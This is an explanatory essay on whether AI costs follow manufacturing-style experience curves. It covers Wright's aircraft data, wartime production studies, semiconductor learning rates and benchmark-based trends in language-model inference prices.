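# Whether AI development shows learning-by-doing like manufactured goods

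## What an experience curve is and how it could apply to AI

An experience curve relates the cost of making one unit of a product to the number of units that producers have already made. For many manufactured goods, unit cost falls by roughly the same percentage each time cumulative output doubles. Solar panels are a common example, and Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, puts the fall in their cost at 20% for every doubling of the number installed. Forecasters use such curves to predict prices. An experience curve may also apply to AI, since the price of running a language model of a given quality has dropped several hundredfold while use has grown enormously, but these two trends alone don't establish one.

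### Wright's aircraft

The pattern entered economics from aircraft engineering. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs in 1936 that set the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. On ordinary axes the line drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes it is straight, which corresponds to the formula

c(X) = c1·X^(−b)

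where c1 is the cost of the first unit, X is cumulative output and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies cost by 2^(−b), however large X already is. The learning rate, meaning the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). (People who train neural networks use "learning rate" for something unrelated, the size of each adjustment to the network.)

Wright's own figure was a 20% reduction per doubling, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the example of a hundredth plane that takes only 80% as much labor as the fiftieth. The percentage stays constant, but each doubling requires more additional units than the last. At this rate a producer needs about 8.6 times the cumulative output to halve its unit cost, and nearly 1,300 times to reduce it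 to a tenth.

Wright applied the 80% to the average cost of all planes built so far, as Hogan (2020) explains in *An Analysis of Learning Curve Theory & Diminishing Rates of Learning*. If the first plane costs 100, the first two average 80, so the second costs 60. J. R. Crawford, writing for Lockheed in the 1940s, instead applied the percentage to the cost of each individual unit, and the sequence 100, 80, 64, 51 follows his method. The choice matters most when the record is short. Hogan generated costs from a unit curve with a 10% learning rate, fitted Wright's averaging version to them, and got a learning rate of 7%.

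Wright had little evidence by later standards. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one case covered fewer than 150 planes and the other fewer than 40. Wright also avoided calling the result a learning curve. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, finds three explanations in Wright's 1936 paper, only one of which is unambiguously about an organisation learning.

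According to StrategyU's *The experience curve*, Bruce Henderson of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) complained that the older learning curve covered only direct labour, and in 1968 he extended it to every cost of getting a product to the customer, including research and advertising. BCG used this wider curve to sell strategy advice, though BCG's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* concedes that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism behind it. "Experience curve" therefore refers to a pattern in the data, and learning-by-doing is one of several possible explanations for it.

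### What else makes costs fall

Learning-by-doing is improvement that comes from producing. Memory chips are a clear example. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, but with experience the share can fall below 10%, because each production run gives engineers information for tuning the next. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports these figures and adds that even this improvement may not be a pure by-product of production, since managers may have to watch for the lessons.

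Economies of scale depend on a plant's current output or size, regardless of how much it made before. In Adam Smith's pin factory, ten workers who divided the labour made 48,000 pins a day, though none of them could have made 20 alone. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, estimated that larger generating units alone would have cut the cost per kilowatt of building American coal plants to 58.5% of its 1908 level by 1970. The cost actually fell to 20.5%, so scale explains a good part of the fall but leaves much of it unexplained. Unlike cumulative output, scale can also shrink. New units got smaller after 1970, and by the same estimate this had raised costs by 41% by 1989.

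Deliberate research is paid work to improve the product or the process, and it can succeed before the factory has made anything. A spillover is knowledge that one producer gains and another uses. Both occurred when NTT, Japan's state-owned telephone company, ran joint research on memory chips and passed designs and production methods to other Japanese firms. Spillovers also come from ordinary production. Irwin and Klenow estimated that a chip maker learned three times as much from making an extra unit itself as from an extra unit made by another firm.

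Finally, an exogenous time trend is a fall in cost that would have happened even if nobody had produced the good. For example, if an aircraft factory closes for five years and reopens with better, cheaper machine tools that came on the market in the meantime, its costs will be lower although it built no aircraft while it was closed.

These causes are distinct in theory but very hard to separate in a cost record. Boeing's Seattle plant delivered five production-version B-17 bombers in September 1941 and 362 in March 1944. Labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. For most of that time cumulative output, monthly output and the calendar all rose together, so a regression of hours on any one of them will fit the data well. Mishina points out that cumulative output is the rate of output added up over time, which makes the effects of learning and scale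 nearly indistinguishable in most statistical studies.

The effect of experience is also hard to separate from a steady fall in costs over time. If cumulative output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, costs fall by 20% every two years, and a plain time trend of that size fits the data equally well. The two explanations predict different costs only if production speeds up or stops. To choose between them, an economist needs a case in which output changed pace for reasons unrelated to cost, such as wartime orders.

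### Two kinds of AI cost

A large language model has two main costs, training and inference. In training, computers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts text well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, which providers measure in tokens (short pieces of text) and usually price per million. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a running cost that grows with use. Training is thus a bit like designing and tooling up for a new aircraft, and inference is a bit like running the assembly line, the stage Wright's curve described.

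Each stage has two different costs to track. Fixed-capability cost is the cost of reaching a set level of performance, and frontier cost is the cost of training or running the most capable model of the day. The two can move in opposite directions, so whether AI appears to follow an experience curve can depend on which one is plotted. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold price drop for comparable or better quality, from the $60 per million input tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-3 in June 2020 to the $0.10 that Google charged for Gemini 2.0 Flash by early 2026. *AI Token Futures Market* roughly estimates that GPT-3 cost $4.6 million to train and its successor, GPT-4, more than $100 million, an increase of more than twentyfold.

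Only the cost of a fixed capability resembles what Wright measured, because the product stays roughly the same only in that case. But the 600-fold drop is in price, and a provider can cut prices without cutting costs by accepting thinner margins. At a 20% learning rate, a 600-fold fall would also require cumulative volume to double nearly 29 times, to about 430 million times its starting level. AI may have a much higher learning rate than aircraft, or most of the fall may have had causes other than production. We can't tell which from prices without volume data.

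### Choosing a unit, a measure of experience and a learner

Fitting an experience curve to AI requires first choosing a unit to price. A token is the easiest choice because it has a posted price, but a token from one model can do more work than a token from another. *Token Arena* (2026) instead proposes dollars per correct answer: the price per token, times the tokens the model uses per problem, divided by the share of answers it gets right. In a hypothetical comparison, a model that charges $1 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per problem and gets half of them right costs 0.4 cents per correct answer. A second model that charges half as much per token, but uses 10,000 tokens per problem and gets 80% right, costs 0.625 cents per correct answer, which is over 50% more.

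The unit could also be a trained model. That suits questions about training cost, but developers make few frontier models and no two are the same product. The analyst therefore has to set a performance standard and compare the cost of reaching it in successive years.

Then there is the measure of experience. McNerney and colleagues had two candidates for coal plants, the number of generating units built and the total capacity installed. AI has at least four:

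- Tokens served, the closest match to aircraft delivered.
- Training compute, the total computation that developers have spent on building models.
- Research effort, in money or researchers' time. A curve against this measure shows the returns to deliberate research, and "learning-by-doing" is a poor name for it.
- User interactions, for products that their makers improve with data from use.

The learning rate can depend heavily on how experience is measured. Suppose a price halves while tokens served double four times and research effort doubles once. The learning rate is then 16% per doubling of tokens served, but 50% per doubling of research effort.

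Measuring experience by tokens served also makes it hard to separate learning from scale. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement by Zhuang and colleagues in which costs fell by a factor of 2.6 when the same kind of hardware handled 48 requests at once instead of 8. A provider with enough customers could have that saving on its first day, but the data would still show costs falling as cumulative tokens rose.

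The last choice is who or what is learning. In aircraft plants it might be the workers, who get better with practice, or the engineers, who hear from the shop floor which parts are hard to build. Mishina notes that cumulative output could stand for either. In AI the "worker" is usually a model whose parameters stay fixed during inference, so any learning from use has to come through people who study the records and improve the software, or through a later round of training. If the lessons spread through published research and engineers who change employers, the whole industry is learning, so one company's output is the wrong measure of experience.

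### Neural scaling laws are a different curve

AI already has a famous set of power laws, and they are easy to mistake for Wright's. Neural scaling laws describe how a network's prediction error falls as its developer uses more parameters, more training data and more computation. A standard version is

error = floor + A/M^0.34 + B/D^0.34

where M is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and A and B are constants. Doubling the data shrinks the last term by 21%, which happens to be almost exactly Wright's figure for aircraft.

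Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, holds that the experience curve in manufacturing and the learning curve of a language model are the same curve. An engineer who plans the training of a language model is, in Novikov's words, "using Wright's curve, with tokens in place of aircraft". The argument starts from a simple learner that meets one situation at a time, meets situation k with probability p_k, and masters each situation the first time it comes up. After D encounters, the chance that the next situation is still unmastered is the sum of p_k·(1 − p_k)^D over all situations. If every situation is equally common, this chance falls exponentially with D. If a few are common and many are rare, with p_k proportional to k^(−(1+β)), it falls as a power of D with exponent β/(1+β). The learner masters the common situations early and then spends its time on increasingly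 rare ones. Researchers derived the same formula independently in studies of assembly and repair work and in neural network theory.

That is a decent explanation of why two such different activities might both produce straight lines on logarithmic axes. Novikov also uses it to warn that the shape of a curve reveals little about the system behind it, because differences between learners, a tail of rare situations, and errors whose components shrink at different speeds all produce power-law curves that an observer can't tell apart. The warning applies equally to experience curves, so a good fit to Wright's formula is weak evidence that anyone learned by doing.

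Wright's curve and a scaling law measure different things, so it is a mistake to equate them. Wright's curve shows how the cost of another unit of the same product, such as a plane, falls as a manufacturer makes more of them. A scaling law shows how the error of one model falls as its developer spends more on it. With the exponents above and the best split between parameters and data, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 59 times as much computation, so each better model costs the developer far more.

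Experience also accumulates in both the network and the developer's staff. A network's experience is the data it has processed during training, and a new network trained from scratch starts without it. The staff keep what they have learned, which can lower the whole scaling curve so that the next model reaches the same error with less computation. An experience curve for AI training would describe how fast the scaling curve falls as the industry's experience grows. A scaling law doesn't describe this because it holds the method fixed.

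Novikov's model assumes a constant goal and constant conditions, which the AI industry has never had for long. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle cases the learner has never met, which is much of what makes a language model useful. Novikov distinguishes learning curves by whether the horizontal axis shows examples, repetitions or resources, and attributes much confusion to mixing them. The remark about tokens and aircraft seems to conflict with that distinction.

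### Three questions for every case

A claim that some part of AI follows an experience curve has to answer the following.

1. What is the unit, and is it still the same good at the end of the period as at the start?
2. What counts as experience, whose experience is it, and does anyone have figures for it?
3. Can the effect of experience be told apart from the passage of time, larger scale and deliberate research? In AI all of these have grown together, and some research gains pay off only for developers who train at large scale.

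## Aircraft, ships and memory chips: how strong the evidence is in manufacturing

Manufacturing has the longest record of experience curves, so it sets the standard for judging claims about AI. The evidence is weaker than the popularity of the curves suggests. Costs have fallen as cumulative output rose for many products, but for most of them a simple time trend fits the data about as well. Falling prices also raise sales, so some of the correlation comes from lower costs increasing output. The best evidence comes from American arms production in the Second World War, when both problems were unusually mild.

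### Experience curves and time trends

In logarithms, the experience curve is

log c = log c1 − b·log X

If log X grows by a constant amount g every year, log c falls by b·g every year. Someone who ignores production and fits a yearly rate of decline μ will therefore get μ = b·g and an equally good fit. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

Solar panels fit Sahal's formula closely. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 41 years of solar panel data, in which the log of the price fell by an average of 0.121 a year and the log of cumulative output rose by an average of 0.318. They estimated b at 0.380, almost exactly 0.121 divided by 0.318.

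A learning rate therefore depends on how fast output grew as well as on how fast costs fell. In the same data, the costs of isopropyl alcohol (a solvent) and of wind turbines both fell by just under 4% a year. Cumulative output grew by about 2% a year for the alcohol and by more than 40% for the turbines, so their estimated learning rates are 69% and 5%. At 2% a year, cumulative output takes about 30 years to double, but the record for isopropyl alcohol covers only nine years, so the 69% is extrapolated from less than one doubling.

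### A forecasting test on 51 products

Two models that fit the past equally well might still differ in how well they predict. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 products, more than half of them chemicals and the rest mostly energy technologies, electronics, consumer durables and food. They estimated both models using only the data from six consecutive years, then forecast the costs that followed. They moved the six-year window along and repeated this as often as the record allowed. To compare volatile products with stable ones, they divided each forecast error by the usual size of that product's yearly fluctuations.

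The experience curve predicted costs only slightly better overall than the time trend. When the time trend predicted too high a cost, the experience curve usually did too, and by a similar amount. The experience curve's advantage seemed largest at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts to judge by there. It also benefited from the true future figures for cumulative output, which Lafond and colleagues supplied and a real forecaster would not have.

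Their formula for the expected error explains the tie. For a forecast τ years ahead that uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error of the experience curve is

σ²·(τ + (τ²/m)·R), with R = r_future² / (s² + r_past²)

Here σ² is the variance of the yearly shocks to cost, r_past and r_future are the average growth rates of cumulative output before and after the forecast date, and s is the standard deviation of the past growth rate. The τ inside the bracket comes from unforeseeable shocks, and the other term comes from error in the estimate of b. If cumulative output grows at a constant rate throughout, R equals 1 and the formula is the same as for a time trend. If growth averages 10% a year throughout but has varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, R falls to one half, because uneven growth makes it easier to see how cost responds to output and so improves the estimate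 of b.

Cumulative output is a running total, so one good or bad year barely changes its growth rate. Lafond and colleagues show that when production grows by about 10% a year with random fluctuations, the variance of growth in cumulative output is only about 5% of the variance of growth in production. For ethylene, a basic chemical, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 5 percentage points for production and about half a point for cumulative output.

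The sample probably favours the experience curve, since most of the data came from published studies of experience curves. Other researchers have reached firmer conclusions, some supporting the experience curve and others a time trend. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 test by Alberth in which the experience curve did far better than a time trend. They also cite work by Magee and others, who measured experience by patents and found that costs kept falling exponentially in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially.

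### Cheaper goods sell more

The direction of causation is a separate problem. A lower price usually raises sales, and sales add to cumulative output, so cost and cumulative output would move together even if factories learned nothing. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argues that estimates of learning are generally too high because they can't separate it from outside progress. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out the model behind the argument in two equations:

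c = c0·X^(−b)·e^(−at)

Q = D0·c^(−ε)·e^(dt)

In the cost equation, cost falls with cumulative output X, and it also falls at a rate a for reasons unrelated to production. In the demand equation, sales Q rise by ε percent when cost falls by 1%, and they also grow at a rate d for other reasons, such as rising incomes. The model assumes that price equals cost. If output grows exponentially, an economist who plots log cost against log cumulative output will measure an exponent of

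(a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

The measured exponent equals the true b if outside progress, a, is zero. If a is positive and b·ε is less than 1, the measured exponent is too high.

In the extreme case where factories learn nothing (b = 0) and demand grows only because the product gets cheaper (d = 0), the measured exponent is 1/ε, which depends only on how buyers respond to price. With ε = 3, a cost that falls by 5% a year for outside reasons raises sales by about 15% a year. The plot then gives an exponent of one third and a learning rate of 21%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft.

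Adding a time trend to the regression does not solve the problem when output grows smoothly, because experience and time then rise almost in step and their effects are hard to separate. When Nordhaus added a trend using data on real products, some of the exponents changed by more than a factor of ten. Thompson simulated costs that depended only on time and on random disturbances that persisted from one period to the next. The standard regression still found an effect of experience, as long as demand responded to price.

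### The Second World War as a natural experiment

In American war production, orders depended little on price and output did not grow smoothly. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which directed industry, issued three criteria for placing contracts, of which speed of delivery came first and none was price. Output then levelled off and fell before the war ended, so cumulative output did not grow at a steady rate over time.

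Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data on this period:

- 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, of which 124 cover aircraft, five cover ships and 23 come from Ford's archives and cover mostly motor vehicles.
- Unit costs for 523 military products of all kinds, at one early and one late date. These come from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
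- Monthly indices of contract prices for the branches of the War Department from January 1942 to August 1945.

For the two monthly datasets they estimated the equation

change in log cost = α + β·(change in log cumulative output) + γ·(change in log monthly output)

where α measures the time trend, β the effect of experience and γ the effect of current scale. They used an equivalent method for the unit costs, which have only two dates. The table converts their estimates of β into learning rates, first from a regression on experience alone and then from one that includes a time trend.

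| Data | Learning rate, experience alone | Learning rate, with time trend | Share of the cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience accounts for most of the rest in each row. Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Monthly output had almost no effect once the regression included experience and time.

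Ford's M-20 armoured car is their clearest single case against economies of scale as the explanation for falling labour hours. Ford began building it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, cut output sharply by the following spring and never returned to the peak. Labour hours per car kept falling almost throughout. If high monthly output had kept the hours down, they should have risen again when output dropped. The M-20 can't rule out a time trend, though, because hours might have fallen over those months however many cars Ford built. The evidence against a pure time trend comes from comparing many products whose output rose and fell at different times.

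The three datasets differ in quality. The effect of experience on labour hours held up in nearly every check. The effect on contract prices disappeared when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their original figure. They also had to guess how much producers had made before the war. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier output equalled 20% of wartime output, because American factories had built roughly 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Under other plausible guesses, the share attributed to time tended to be larger, up to about 70%.

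Results also varied a great deal between products. Contract prices for the Quartermaster branch, which bought ordinary goods such as clothing, rose during the war even as output accumulated. American industry had made clothing in large quantities for decades, so a few more years of production added little to its experience. Even so, an experience curve predicts a small fall in price rather than a rise.

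### Did the war really set demand?

The claim that orders didn't depend on cost is more accurate for the country as a whole than for a single factory. Strategy decided whether the armed forces needed bombers or fighters, but officials then gave the orders to plants they expected to deliver. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) found that aircraft production lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive during the previous twelve months, so the usual learning curve partly reflects how well the government picked its suppliers. Most of the labour series that Lafond and colleagues used come from the aircraft industry, which makes their 14% estimate less reliable than it looks.

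To get around the problem, Ilzetzki predicted each production line's orders from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. When the military wanted more fighters, for example, every fighter line tended to get more orders, regardless of its own efficiency. A 1% increase in demand, measured this way, raised output per labour hour by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had started the war with their machinery in heavy use. These plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods under high demand, and they passed more of the work to subcontractors.

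Demand made factories more productive, even after Ilzetzki removed the effect of picking good suppliers, but it is less clear that accumulated experience was the reason. After Ilzetzki controlled for current output, the effect of cumulative output faded quickly. That could mean that scale mattered more, or that plants learned and then forgot, and Ilzetzki stresses that the data can't separate these possibilities well. Lafond and colleagues found the opposite, a strong effect of experience and hardly any effect of scale, and nobody has fully reconciled the two results.

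### Machinery, pressure and research

The apparent effect of cumulative output can also include the effects of other things that grew alongside it. Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers to a standard design, were for decades a textbook case of learning-by-doing. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to learning from production. Thompson collected better data on the yards' capital in 2001 and found that this explanation greatly overstated learning, because labour productivity had risen mostly as a result of the yards having more equipment and facilities.

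A yard that buys cranes needs fewer workers per ship, but it has to pay for the cranes, so labour hours can fall much faster than total cost. The same problem may affect the wartime data as a whole. In the series that Lafond and colleagues collected, labour hours per unit fell by 6.6% a month, while unit costs fell by only 0.8%. They suggest two possible reasons: extra capital and the large share of aircraft in the labour data. But capital can't explain everything. When Ilzetzki controlled for factory floor space and investment in machinery, productivity still rose with demand by about as much as it did without those controls.

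Boeing's B-17 bomber is harder to reconcile with the experience curve. Mishina also took capital into account and found that productivity at the Seattle plant stopped growing when Boeing scaled production down. Cumulative output was still rising, so Mishina rejected it as the source of the gains. Design changes probably don't explain the gains either, because Boeing had largely frozen the design after the first 134 of 6,981 planes. The M-20 points the other way, and Lafond and colleagues say that Mishina's result does not hold across their data. But Mishina's result fits Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants improved most when orders strained their capacity. A plant may learn much more from working out how to double its output than from building another hundred planes at a pace it can already manage.

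In the chemical industry, much of the fall in costs seems to have come from deliberate research. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied the costs of individual products in detail. Lafond and colleagues report that costs followed production most closely for products on which the company had run specific research projects to improve the process. Sinclair and colleagues argue that past output encourages research, because a company that has sold a lot of a chemical expects to sell more, so a cheaper process is worth more to it. Production would then cause lower costs, but only indirectly, and only if someone pays for the research.

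Research can also raise unit costs. Dosi and others found that among Indian firms, unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with cumulative output, apparently because the research went into better products. If learning is measured only by cost per unit, this progress looks like a failure to learn. Wartime factories mostly avoided the problem by mass-producing fixed designs and leaving many later changes to separate modification centres. The wartime estimates are therefore less distorted by changes in quality, but they are also a less reliable guide to products whose designs change quickly.

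Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research for their wartime products, so they present their experience effect as the combined result of everything that grows with production of a particular good, including any research that production encouraged. The effect is better read as an upper limit on learning-by-doing in the strict sense than as a measure of it.

### Memory chips

Chips are the part of AI made in factories, so the evidence on them bears directly on AI. For years the standard figure was a 28% fall in cost with each doubling of output. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department study, which took its data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter, compared the average price of integrated circuits with their total output from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for nothing else.

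Irwin and Klenow used much better data. They had each firm's quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. They estimated an average learning rate of 20%. They found no difference in learning speed between Japanese firms and others, though many Americans at the time believed that Japanese firms learned faster. They also found that firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

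If a firm learns three times as much from each chip it makes as from each chip a rival makes, a firm with a tenth of world output would still get three quarters of its effective experience from other firms. An analyst who plotted this firm's costs against only its own output would leave out most of that experience.

In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with data from 2004 to 2019. They studied foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and estimated a learning rate of about 22%, with strong spillovers across borders. When they left those spillovers out, the estimated learning effects became much smaller. They suspect that customers and suppliers carry knowledge from one foundry to another, and they note that firms can also choose to withhold it.

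Researchers disagree about how much experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found weak effects in two of the seven generations they studied and none in the other five. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found widespread learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Goldberg and colleagues also found that foundries applied lessons from one manufacturing technology to another. If experience doesn't carry over, each new generation starts with high costs again, and the total number of chips ever made is a poor guide to what it costs to make.

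The chip studies raise the same doubts about causes as the studies of ships and chemicals. Yield, the share of chips that work, accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve to deliberate work on raising yields rather than to production volume itself. Some of the resulting knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers developed the process, so the company loses that knowledge when it moves the process elsewhere. For microprocessors, Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* attributes progress to the repeated purchase of better equipment from outside suppliers. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* reports smaller learning effects in DRAM once the analysis accounts for firms that make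 several products at once. Learning was also faster early in a chip's life, so a rate estimated from the first years of production would overstate learning in later years.

### When output changes pace

These disputes matter to a forecaster mainly when output speeds up or stops. Suppose a product's cost has been falling by 10% a year, and experience and time each account for half of that, roughly as they did in the war. If cumulative output then grows twice as fast, cost should fall by about 15% a year. A pure experience curve would predict 19%, and a pure time trend 10%. If production stops, the cost of making the product should still fall by about 5% a year.

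The even split is an average over very different goods, and the half attributed to experience includes any research and machinery that came with higher output. The manufacturing evidence therefore supports an effect of experience on cost, but the effect is partial and varies widely between products. A 20% learning rate in the raw data can come from quick learning in the factory, better machines, or customers buying more as the price falls.

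## The price of running language models

Inference is the part of AI closest to Wright's assembly line, and researchers can track its posted prices. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of roughly five to ten a year since 2024. By comparison, solar panels became about 11% cheaper a year. The fall in inference prices implies a learning rate of about 35% to 65% when set against the token volumes that Google and OpenAI have disclosed. But much of the fall came from newly trained models, better chips and thinner margins, so these rates are a poor measure of what providers learned by serving tokens.

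### The price of a fixed score

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is the nearest thing AI has to the cost of an unchanging product. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated these costs for three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs to fix). They took token prices from web pages the Internet Archive saved between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. They used the lowest price when several companies hosted the same model.

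They then estimated

log(benchmark price) = β0 + β1·logit(score) + β2·t + error

where t is the date and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), a transformation that gives more weight to each point gained near the top of the scale. The coefficient β2 measures how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both score and price, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore it.

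On this basis, the price fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold for AIME (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points it is compatible with anything from a price rise to a 32-fold fall. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the three estimates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

The rate of decline also varies widely around these averages. With models grouped into bands by GPQA Diamond score, the price of the cheapest model fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. The first model to reach a high score is often large and inefficient, which leaves a lot of room for savings, while a weak model may already be small and cheap.

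### Why an earlier estimate was far larger

In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. They picked many scores that well-known models had reached across six benchmarks. For each score, they listed the successively cheaper models that matched it and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price.

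The steepest of these lines, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on four prices over seven months. A million tokens cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 that December, when Microsoft's small model Phi 4 reached the same score. The price fell about 60-fold, which amounts to 900-fold a year only if the same pace continues for another five months. One of the slowest lines, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a general knowledge test, is based on six prices over 19 months and falls about 9-fold a year.

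Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figures. They counted the tokens each model used, while Epoch AI compared prices per token. Their data start later, so they miss any unusually fast price falls in the technology's first years. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI.

The third reason seems the most convincing. Counting tokens matters a great deal for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, but Epoch AI excluded those models. It checked six trends among the models it kept and found that the full cost of taking the test fell at rates similar to the price per token. The largest gap was between 200-fold and 400-fold a year. The later start doesn't explain much either, because Epoch AI found the fastest falls after January 2024, and its median rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped the earlier data.

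Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figures. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in price at very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It describes the 2025 estimates as poor evidence on this point, partly because developers may have tuned small models to the benchmarks, which would affect the newer estimates too. Models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a given level of usefulness may have fallen more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

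### Two price records from 2026

Epoch AI gives an example in which the number of tokens matters more than their price. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Since the newer model used less than an eighth as many tokens, each token must have cost nearly three times as much, so a curve of price per token would have shown the technology getting more expensive.

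*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* follows 62 published prices through early 2026 and finds much slower falls. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, or fell 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. Prices of the most expensive models showed almost no trend. These estimates don't hold quality constant. The tiers are also price bands, so when the price of some capability drops from $6 to $0.40 per million tokens, it moves to a cheaper tier, and neither tier's trend captures the full fall. Time also explains only 19% of the variation in the economy tier and 31% in the middle one.

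The same work also has a measure that includes quality, by which price-performance quadrupled during 2024 but improved by less than 4% over 2025. This measure depends only on whichever model offers the most quality points per dollar, and in March 2026 the leaders were two tiny models at $0.01 per million tokens. High-scoring models could become far cheaper without affecting it.

### The best models cost more to run

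Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the model with the record score on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The estimate rests on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size. They illustrate how both trends can hold with a technology whose price falls tenfold while a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, so the best score costs ten times as much. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

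Some of the progress in scores also came from this spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of the test constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast among models that were good value when they came out. The difference was much smaller for mathematics and software.

Customers' bills reflect both trends. Google's chief executive said in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that many companies had used up their annual token budgets by May. OpenAI's chief executive called cost concerns a "huge issue", according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

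If an analyst plotted the cost of the best model against cumulative tokens, the curve would slope upwards, and the learning rate would be negative. The cost would rise because the product had improved, as with the research-intensive Indian firms.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score into three parts: shrinking profit margins, cheaper hardware and greater algorithmic efficiency. Their method relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can host them. Hosts of the same model compete directly, so their prices should stay close to their costs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in open-weight prices to technical progress, and any faster fall in the prices of other models to shrinking margins. They then remove a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs from the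 technical part and attribute the rest to algorithmic efficiency, which here includes better training data and new model designs as well as better code.

The table applies this method to their published estimates. The three factors in each column multiply to give the total.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |
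| Total fall in price | 5.3 | 11.7 |

Estimates from the two benchmarks are similar for algorithmic efficiency, at about 3-fold a year, but differ for competition. The similarity is partly luck, because the confidence intervals run from about 1.5 to 7 or 8. The efficiency estimate also depends on leaving out models that were poor value when they were released. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA Diamond figure drops to 0.85, which means no gain. Gundlach and colleagues defend the exclusion by saying that the developers of those models often had other aims, such as speed.

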